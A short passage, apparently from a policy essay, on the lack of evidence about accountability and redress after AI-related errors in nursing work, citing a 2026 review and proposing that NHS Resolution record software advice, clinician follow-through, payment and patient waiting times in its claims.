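There is little evidence on how any of these arrangements works after something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports published up to September 2026 and found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error. Most of the systems reviewed do more than give advice, and the search did not cover studies of simpler decision aids. NHS Resolution could start to fill the gap by recording, for the claims it already has, what the software advised, whether the clinician followed it, who paid and how long the patient waited.
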